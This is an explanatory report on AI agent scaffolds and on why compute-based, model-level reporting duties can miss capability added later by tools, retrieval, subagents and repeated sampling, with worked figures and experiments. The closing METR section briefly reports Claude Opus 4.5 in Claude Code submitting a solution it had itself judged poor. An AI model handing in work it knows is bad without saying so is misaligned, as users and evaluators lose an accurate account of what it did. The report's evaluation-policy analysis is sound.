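# Agent scaffolds and the limits of model-level AI reporting

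## What a scaffold is and what model-level reporting covers

A large language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. People almost never use one on its own. Other software passes it the user's question, returns its answer, and often connects it to tools such as a search engine or a calculator. This software affects what the model gets right. Suppose a model has to multiply 48,317 by 7,926. With instructions to give only the answer, it must produce all nine digits without any working, and it may well make a mistake. With instructions to show its working first, it can split the problem into smaller products and add them up, which tends to go better. With a calculator, it only has to enter the two numbers correctly and copy out the result, 382,960,542. Testing the model on a thousand such problems in each of these three ways would probably give three different scores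 for arithmetic, even though its weights, the numbers in the network that are set by training, would be the same throughout.

There is no special reason to treat any one of those scores as the model's real ability. Even the simplest test needs somebody to write the instructions and choose a rule for turning the network's raw output (a list of probabilities for the next piece of text) into words. Mathematics tests for AI often ban calculators, which is sensible for comparing networks but less helpful for finding out what the public can do with one, because the public can use calculators.

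This matters for regulation because many of the duties governments have placed on AI developers concern the trained network, and whether a network is covered depends largely on how much computing power was used to train it.

### Model, scaffold, system and agent

The *model* is the trained network alone, a set of weights that turns an input into an output. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) adds that a model by itself has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

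The *scaffold* is the software around the model that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context (the text it receives at each step). A model cannot run a calculator, but it can output a line in an agreed format that names the calculator and two numbers to multiply. When the scaffold finds such a line, it pauses the model, runs the multiplication in an ordinary program, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again with the longer text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also uses a calculator to illustrate the word in its glossary.

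A scaffold is also commonly called a "harness". Some engineers distinguish the two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that shape the model's input, and "harness" for the code that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and stops the run. According to Hugging Face, this distinction is most useful to people who train agents. In other contexts, either word can refer to everything in an agent except the model.

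An *AI system* is a model together with its scaffold, tools, data access and interface, as people use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, in an example from Bengio and colleagues, is a system that joins several models of different sizes to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Many systems also include filters that block harmful requests or answers, so a system can do less than its model could. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and found no consistent line between "model" and "system". They proposed that the model include only its trained parameters and architecture.

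An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write it as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, a model and a harness, and divide the harness into six jobs. An agent that has to repair a faulty program shows all six:

- **Observation:** the harness runs the program's tests and turns the error message into text for the model.
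- **Context:** it selects which files to include, since they will rarely all fit.
- **Control:** it calls the model, reads the reply, and either calls the model again or ends the run.
- **Action:** when the reply contains an edit or a command, it carries that out.
- **State:** it stores the plan, the edited files and a log of earlier attempts.
- **Verification and governance:** it reruns the tests, refuses commands that the user has not permitted, and can undo an edit that made things worse.

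The model diagnoses the problem and proposes each edit. If its first guess is wrong, it receives the failed test as new input and can try again.

How much independence a system needs to count as an agent is a matter of taste. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of deployed agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required a system to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, change things in its surroundings, and handle loosely specified tasks. In practice they looked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and permission to write to a computer. By that standard, the model with a calculator is a system with a scaffold but not an agent.

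### Who builds scaffolds

Model developers build scaffolds for their own models. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both write and repair software. The developer can adjust the model and the scaffold to suit each other.

Independent vendors sell agents that run on other companies' models. Devin, which automates software engineering, and Manus, which handles research and data analysis, both came from firms that had not trained a frontier model (one among the most capable).

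Companies and individuals also build scaffolds for their own customers, for their own use, or for anyone who wants the code. Some use an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send text to a model on the developer's servers. Retailers' customer-service chatbots often work this way. Others download open weights, which a developer has published, and run the model on machines they control. Several open-source projects supply ready-made scaffolds, including OpenHands, OpenClaw and AutoGPT. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI scaffolding* describes AutoGPT as a scaffolded version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

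Vendors and these smaller builders are all *downstream developers*, meaning that they build on or modify a model that someone else trained. The company that trained the model may know little about what they make. If they use its API, the company receives the text that their scaffold sends but not the scaffold's code. If they download the weights, it receives nothing. Some builders are malicious. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a cyber espionage campaign.

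Many builders share very few models. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents and found that nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. Their selection may somewhat exaggerate this concentration, because they included only general-purpose products that work off the shelf and have either a large following or a prominent company behind them. That leaves out internal tools and anything that takes engineering skill to set up. One public list of agentic products has more than 600 entries.

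### Why reporting duties settled on models

*Model-level reporting* means duties to disclose information about a particular model, test it or register it, when the model itself triggers those duties. A developer might have to notify a regulator that it is training a model above a certain size, test the model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and submit or publish the results. Such reporting is one part of what Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call model-level governance in *Position: Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*. The term covers every measure that depends on a model's capability profile (what it can do, and how well), including securing the weights and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

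Model-level reporting is attractive partly because few companies can afford to develop a leading system from scratch. Bengio and colleagues estimate that doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A regulator that deals with those few companies indirectly reaches most of the products that downstream developers build on their models, and the companies can afford to comply.

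It also helps that training can be measured with a single number. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. Ten thousand such chips would perform roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days if they were never idle. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins and calculate it before release. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. There is no standard method of counting, but Heim and Koessler think this matters little, because the compute used in large training runs has been growing about fourfold a year and small counting errors are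 negligible by comparison.

A number that is easy to count would be useless if it had no bearing on risk. The link comes from *scaling laws*, which are regularities that researchers found between the compute spent on training and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In the simplest form the loss L falls as a power of compute C:

L = a · C⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10⁻ᵇ, so a developer can forecast a large model's loss from a series of small ones. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability makes misuse more serious, and it also leads more people to rely on the model, which makes its failures more serious. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder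 one for risk.

They therefore propose using a compute threshold only as an initial filter to identify which models a regulator should examine, with closer tests then determining what precautions each model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with separate functions that cannot replace one another. Direct measures of capability or risk would track the danger better than compute does, but they are hard to obtain early, and the number of users is unknown before a model is released. This is a sound argument for using compute to decide which models to examine first. Rules in both Europe and the United States adopted this approach, although the American executive order that did so has since been revoked.

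Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to dodge, because a developer who trains with less compute generally ends up with a weaker and so less risky model. This supporting argument is right about training but more open to objection once a scaffold is involved, since connecting a calculator to a model, or adding any other part of a scaffold, does not increase its training compute. Heim and Koessler knew that improvements after the main training run could raise capability significantly. They still recommended counting only the main run, partly because the scaling laws describe only that run, and partly because downstream developers often make the later changes and nobody could sensibly remeasure the model after each one. Compute is convenient to administer because it stays fixed while people go on building around the model.

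### The assumption underneath

Goemans and colleagues say that model-level reporting assumes a model's capabilities depend mainly on how much compute and data went into training it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models and so has an interest in where duties fall. The others are at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They want other measures to supplement model-level rules rather than replace them, because they think more and more progress comes from "non-model gains", which are improvements that do not come from a better base model. Scaffolds are one of several sources of these gains.

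The assumption holds well enough if scaffolds add little. It also holds, for practical purposes, if they add a lot but the developer builds good scaffolds itself and tests the model inside them, since the report then includes the gain. It fails when the gain is large and somebody else finds it after release.

A little notation makes this exact. Let S(m) be all the systems that anyone could build around a model m, and let φ(s) be the score of a system s on some task. Before release the developer has time to try only some of those systems, T(m), and reports the best score among them. What the report misses is

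max φ(s) over S(m) − max φ(s) over T(m)

If the scores are accurate, this difference is never negative, because T(m) is a subset of S(m). It is a form of the *elicitation gap*, where elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The difference can grow over time, because new tools and techniques enlarge S(m) while a report written at release does not change.

Whether there is a problem to solve depends on the size of the gap, which could be small. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most striking scaffolded systems used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. They also think that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance capability. They worry about the minority that do, and about the growing number of people who can build such systems.

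The other question is whether *system-level duties* would be workable. These are legal duties that a deployed AI system triggers and that concern that system. They would cover the calculator, the search engine and the loop. But systems would be less convenient to regulate than models, because they are numerous and cheap to build, their makers change them often, and no single measure like training compute identifies the ones that matter. A large gap alone would therefore not justify such duties. If regulators could not find the systems or keep up with the changes, they might do better to place obligations on the companies involved, or on the cloud providers that run the models.

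## How tools, retrieval and orchestration add capability

Because a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, it can add capability only through the text it gives the model, what it does with the reply, and how often it calls the model again. In most agents, all three happen in one loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's Codex, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

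### One task through the loop

Codex starts by assembling a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a description of each tool the model may request (including a shell that runs commands, and a web search), a note on which folders Codex may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. Codex sends all of this to the model, which can reply with a message for the user or a request for a tool.

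In Bolin's example, the model requests `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. Because the prompt now contains the file, the model can draft a diagram that fits the project and request an edit to insert it. The loop continues until the model replies with a message, such as "I added a diagram", and no tool request. Codex then hands control back to the user. If the user complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, Codex adds the complaint to the conversation so far and the loop starts again.

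This stopping rule is rather weak because the run ends when the model stops requesting tools, even if the diagram is poor or unfinished. A builder can tighten the rule, for instance by making the agent continue until a set of tests passes, and can cap the number of steps or the spending.

The prompt grows with every pass. Each model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in one call, counting both input and output. A run with hundreds of tool calls may fill it. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex *compacts* it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, this was only a summary that the model wrote on request. Long prompts also cost money. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a hundred-step run ends with a history of 100,000 tokens but sends about five million in total, because every call resends everything before it.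 Codex keeps the cost down by leaving the earlier part of the prompt unchanged, so that the server can reuse its computation from the previous call.

### Why repeated calls help

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives one explanation, based on path-finding, of why such a plain procedure improves a model that can already reason. In the example, a model can only look up whether a street runs from one junction to another on a large map of one-way streets. A scaffold can keep a list of the junctions it has reached, ask the model about the streets leading out of each, and add the new junctions to the list. It will eventually find out whether any route leads from the start to the destination, even though each question is trivial.

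A transformer (the usual design for a language model) has a fixed number of layers, so it goes through a fixed number of processing stages each time it runs. Gai and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer the route question for every map in one go, even if it first writes out a short chain of working. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture that implies circuits of constant depth cannot solve path-finding in general. The scaffold provides the additional processing stages and memory needed.

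Gai and colleagues also tested the idea on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A scaffold that called the model 85 times per problem and combined candidate solutions in a tree got 43.6% right. They then trained a copy of the model on transcripts of those runs to solve each problem in a single pass, but its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained the same way, matched the scaffold's accuracy. So on these problems, the smaller model with the scaffold did roughly as well as a model more than twice its size. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, training a model to write out more of its working also closed the gap, which suggests that models that reason at length before answering may need less scaffolding of this kind.

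Tools can do things that no number of extra model calls would, such as fetch today's news or multiply exactly. A scaffold can also move part of the reasoning into ordinary code. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The best ones had GPT-5.4-mini extract the relevant facts in a fixed format and then solved the problem with a conventional program. GPT-5.4-mini could write useful scaffolds for itself, but the stronger models wrote much better ones. Part of the gain came from regularities in the benchmark and might not carry over to other work. Even so, the result makes it harder to report a model's abilities at release, because the best scaffold for it may come from a model that does not exist yet.

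### Errors over many steps

A simplified example shows why long tasks are hard and why checks help. Suppose a job takes twenty steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a check after each step catches and repairs half of the errors, each step ends up right 97.5% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

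Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, the agent can complete a task of about

H = ln s / ln p

steps with probability s. At even odds (s = 0.5), the 95% agent can manage 13 steps and the 97.5% agent 27. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the job, so a modest improvement on single steps can make a large difference to what an agent can finish.

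The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, naming one word per turn, and asking for a running total. The largest model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having got every total right had fallen below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Models made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, and larger models were no less susceptible, but models trained to reason before answering resisted the effect. The formula therefore overestimates success when errors lead to more errors, and underestimates it when an agent notices a failed command and tries something else.

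Real checks also cost money and miss some errors. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small model that picks out the steps of a coding agent that seem worth checking, then samples alternative actions and ranks them. It intervened in 3.43% of steps and raised the share of tasks that the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved from 75.47% to 77.20%, for 9% more cost. Checking every step cost far more and brought no consistent benefit. The gain from selective checking was much smaller than in the toy example, where the check was free and repaired half of all errors.

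### Retrieval, planners and subagents

In the README example, the model could name the file it needed. When the useful text could be anywhere in thousands of documents, a scaffold can use *retrieval*. A common method is to cut the documents into passages and convert each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the prompt. Suppose a model can correctly answer half of a company's questions about its own products without retrieval. If retrieval finds the right passage for 80% of the rest, and the model answers correctly from it 90% of the time, the score rises from 50% to 86%. Retrieval can supply missing knowledge, but as Guo and colleagues point out, better input to each step does not help an agent detect a mistake or recover from one.

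*Planner-executor* designs separate deciding what to do from doing it. One model call writes a plan, others carry out the parts, and the planner revises the plan as results come back. The written plan also helps the agent keep to its goal after earlier history has dropped out of the prompt. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent can act directly, delegate a subtask or finish. When it delegates, it specifies the new agent's instructions, context, tools and model, so it can send easier subtasks to cheaper models.

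METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a more deliberative scaffold called Triframe. Before every action, an advisor call suggests a strategy, several actor calls propose actions in parallel, and several rater calls compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. If Triframe's raters removed half of the bad actions, success on a twenty-step job would rise from 36% to 60%, the same gain as from the check in the toy arithmetic. However, every action requires several model calls, and if the raters run on the same model as the actors, they may miss the same errors.

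A main agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, called *subagents*. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which Claude Code and Codex both support. Each subagent has its own context window, specialised instructions and a restricted set of tools, and returns only its results. Suppose a job requires reading ten reports of 20,000 tokens each. A single agent would end up with 200,000 tokens in its prompt. Ten subagents could each read one report at the same time and return a 500-token summary, adding only 5,000 tokens to the main agent's prompt. But subagents do not see the main agent's context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the main agent must therefore give each of them enough background, often repeating the same information.

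The Chinese developer Moonshot reported that its model Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps, and that K2.6 could direct 300 through 4,000, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Moonshot also trained K2.5 specifically to create and coordinate subagents, so some of the orchestration skill is in the model's weights, and it would be hard to say how much of the system's performance comes from the scaffold.

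### Choosing among several attempts

A scaffold can also have the model attempt the whole task several times and submit one of the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of N attempts is right (their *coverage*) is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer. But the user wants one answer, and picking one of the ten at random would still be right only 20% of the time. The scaffold needs a verifier to tell good attempts from bad ones. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues formally that repeated sampling makes a good answer more likely to turn up, but that selecting it reliably requires a further signal, such as the result of running the code or checking the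 proof.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a scaffold that submits a random choice from the attempts its verifier accepts. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

If the same ten attempts, each with a 20% chance of being correct, are checked by a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then a is 0.18, s is 0.26, and the system succeeds 66% of the time. A thousand attempts would raise this to only 69%, because the system would always have an answer to submit, but about three in ten of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

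Repeated attempts at a problem are not independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. The coverage formula, which assumes independence, predicts that it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Iyengar found 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model gave limited help, since the two tended to fail on the same problems. Adding judges had a similar weakness: on a related benchmark, about a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. With enough attempts, at least one was correct on 98% of the mathematics problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%. The largest gains are probably in fields where answers can be checked easily and reliably, which is truer of software and formal mathematics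 than of, say, business strategy.

### Where orchestration fails

Adding agents does not reliably improve results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts. On a planning game where each move depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A team has to use part of its computing budget on messages, and each message leaves out some of the information the sending agent had.

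Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task set. I would not put much weight on that exact figure, because their statistical model accounts for little more than a third of the variation in results, but the general idea has held up with newer models. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that subagents gave a small gain over a single agent at several times the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence to the single agent's prompt recovered part of that gain far more cheaply. The one lasting advantage of teams of agents was that they wrote more modular code. When single agents ran long enough to cost as much as the teams, the teams still tended to finish ahead, unless their code broke.

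*SwarmBench* (2026) compared how many subagents ran at once with how much time they saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but its speed-up was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. To save time, the main agent has to keep subagents from waiting unnecessarily for one another or duplicating work, problems that are also familiar in human organisations.

Errors can also spread. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams whose members worked separately, with no check on their results, amplified errors 17.2 times. Teams with a central coordinator that checked the work still amplified them 4.4 times.

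Compaction and subagents can also lose needed context, because they keep prompts short by leaving information out, and a scaffold cannot always identify in advance which details will matter. *Harness as a Language* (2026) tested agents on a simulated year at college, made up of 1,284 sequential tasks. It looked closely at one late task that depended on recalling much earlier information. A conventional scaffold with subagents failed this task in all 12 runs, a scaffold with a dedicated memory system solved it in 4 of 12, and the paper's own design solved it in 5 of 6. The researchers chose this single task to show where their design had an advantage, so the result is weak evidence about average performance. But keeping everything in the prompt causes problems too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a simple count while it processed items, and inserting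 extra blocks of text into its context disrupted the count much more than the processing.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These additions improve different things. It is hard to compare seven more points on a mathematics test with five more on a coding test, and harder still to compare either with the benefit of a larger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A model trained with compute C is scored with the addition, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model would need to reach the same score without it. The *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C.

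A huge compute-equivalent gain may just mean that the benchmark hardly responds to training compute. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, and a new tool adds 7. The tool is then equivalent to a 10^(7/10), or about fivefold, increase in compute. If tenfold compute added only 2 points, the same tool would be equivalent to a 10^(7/2), or more than three thousandfold, increase, even though it still added 7 points.

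Davidson and colleagues surveyed additions in five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset). Often they could give only a lower bound. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one on a mathematics benchmark. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute, so the verifier was worth more than 26-fold. Here are some of their estimates:

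| Addition | Category | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text | Tools | Over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
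| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Solution choice | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

Most of the additions in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Running costs varied far more. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people who could never afford to train a frontier model could still extend one, and that rules based on training compute would miss these extensions. They therefore concluded that safety tests should leave a margin for later improvements.

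The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and the individual numbers were never very solid. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments, and the researchers who reported those results had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. Some of the large models in the comparisons had been poorly trained for their size, which exaggerated the gains. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the value of chain of thought with newer models, they got smaller figures. Many of the gains were also narrow. Toolformer was no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Several of the additions involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so they are not purely scaffolds.

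The most important limitation for this report is that the unit cannot measure what an agent gains from tools that let it do something new. A bare model cannot browse the web or run a laboratory robot, and no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent that can, so C′ has no sensible value. The unit works best for additions that make a model somewhat better at what it already does.

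Later work has extended the method without removing these problems. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that training models to reason at length improved results on mathematics and science benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute, though the plausible range for some models was 1 to 100 times. For one pair of Claude models, about half of the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model produce more text before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined improvements to training itself and found that most of those it tested had a combined compute saving of less than tenfold. It also distinguished savings that are the same at every scale from savings that vary with scale. This matters for scaffolds too, because a compute-equivalent gain measured on a small model may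 not apply to a large one.

### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues classify non-model gains by what the builder has to supply. An *inference gain* comes from using more computing power to run the model. With one technique for combining many attempts, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. A *systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompting and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Their main example is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.

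An *asset gain* comes from something that the developer and its testers do not have, such as classified data, unpublished vulnerabilities or specialised hardware. Few people hold such assets, and outsiders can hardly measure what they add. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the effect could be large, citing a survey by Davidson and colleagues as evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. That seems a weak basis for the claim, because the survey's estimates of that size came from fine-tuning on scientific papers and on examples of people following instructions, neither of which was a restricted asset. Davidson and colleagues also thought some of their highest figures implausible.

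Goemans and colleagues also expect complicated systems to gain more from stronger models, while simple tools come to matter less. This is compatible with what Kim and colleagues found, despite the apparent conflict. A stronger model can do more jobs alone, and a team of agents adds little to those jobs. But the stronger model might also let a team do harder jobs that were not feasible before.

In practice, the different kinds of gain usually occur together. An agent that searches for software vulnerabilities needs a debugger and a way to test its findings, which are systems gains. It also needs enough inference compute to examine a lot of code and try many attacks. A government agency might add its own list of undisclosed flaws. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining additions usually gives less than the product of their separate gains, because several additions may fix the same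 errors.

Sometimes, though, two additions help only in combination. Suppose again that each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success. Making ten attempts and submitting one at random still succeeds 20% of the time. So does making one attempt and checking it with a perfect verifier, because the verifier can reject a wrong answer but cannot replace it. Making ten attempts and using the verifier to select a correct one succeeds 89% of the time. A tester who tried the extra attempts and the verifier separately would conclude that neither helps.

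## How much a scaffold changes results when the model is fixed

The direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to change the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed. Some researchers who have tried this detected no difference between scaffolds, while others found that the same model scored more than 40 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another.

Neither result directly measures the elicitation gap in a developer's report, because the experiments mostly measure the difference between the best and worst of a few scaffolds. That difference would be irrelevant if the developer had used the best of them, and smaller than the gap if a much better scaffold existed elsewhere.

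### A preregistered experiment

Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold.

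The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. In the second, "planner-actor-rater", one role divided up the task, another carried out the parts and a third reviewed progress. In the last, "planner-then-executor", the model wrote a plan without tools, and the plan was then carried out from a fresh prompt. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in ascending order of capability, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

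A software fault complicates the results. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code for a web page request that Anthropic's own software library could not read, and the attempt crashed. Most of the damage fell on Opus and Sonnet, on Level 2, in the two planning scaffolds. Starace therefore calculated the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold in more than one way:

| Model | Level 1 gap, crashes left out | Level 2 gap, crashes counted as wrong | Level 2 gap, crashes left out |
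|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline result is a 28-point gap for Opus, which got 84% of Level 2 questions right with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct. Counting crashes as wrong answers halves the gap. The smaller gap would be correct if every crashed attempt would have failed anyway, and the larger one if crashed attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. The true gap is probably somewhere in between, because the crashes hit attempts that fetched web pages, and those may have been harder than average. When Starace kept only the questions that every combination had completed at least once, the gaps stayed close to those with crashes counted as wrong.

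On Level 1, the correction instead shrinks the gap for Opus from 13 points to 3, because ReAct was the best scaffold for Opus there and the crashes had lowered the other two scaffolds' scores.

Starace had predicted a gap of at least ten points for at least one model on Level 1, and Haiku's gap was well above that under every method of counting. The results did not support the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, the Level 1 gap shrinks as the models get stronger (25, 13 and 3 points), but the Level 2 gap does not (26, 22 and 28). The levels probably differ because Opus already answered 83% of the Level 1 questions with the plainest scaffold, which left the other scaffolds little to add. The results also do not show that stronger models are generally more sensitive, since GPT-5.5 had small gaps on both levels.

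The experiment has other problems. Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, and half of the thirty combinations of model, scaffold and level are missing attempts. Contrary to the plan, the models ran with their reasoning modes off, because the cost of reasoning was hard to predict. A model that reasons before it acts may already do some of a separate planner's work, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in ordinary use.

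The tools also differed. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct ran as the testing software supplied it, with a simulated web browser and no editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus's odds of answering correctly were about three and a half times as high with either planning scaffold as with ReAct. The two planning scaffolds had different designs but the same tools, and they gave Opus almost the same advantage, which suggests that much of the 28 points may come from the tools. This hardly matters for reporting, since tools are part of a scaffold, but it makes it harder to conclude that planning helps.

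Comparing the two planning scaffolds avoids this problem and still shows some differences. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86% with planner-then-executor and 75% with planner-actor-rater, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On Level 1, Haiku scored only 23% with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with either alternative. Starace had expected planner-then-executor to do especially well on questions that came with documents. It beat ReAct by a larger margin on those questions than on others in only one of ten cases, and that difference disappeared when the crashes were excluded. Only 16 questions came with documents, so this was not a strong test.

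### Weak and strong baselines

A February 2026 test by METR seems to point the other way. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, roughly the length, in human working time, of tasks an agent can complete half the time. Most of its measurements use the ReAct or Triframe scaffolds. People sometimes object that these must understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

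METR used the bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to chance. This method draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so the two were nearly tied. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Raising the token budget barely changed the result for Opus in Claude Code. METR had given Opus 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, whichever scaffold they ran in, and these limits could have held back the commercial products. Opus in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it approached its limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens.

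The other main caveat is that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work and redirecting it, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end and submitted its solution despite identifying it as poor at the last step. METR also tested Codex with GPT-5, although GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI trained for coding, might have suited it better. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold probably does not make a huge difference for recent models, and its tests could easily have missed a moderate one.

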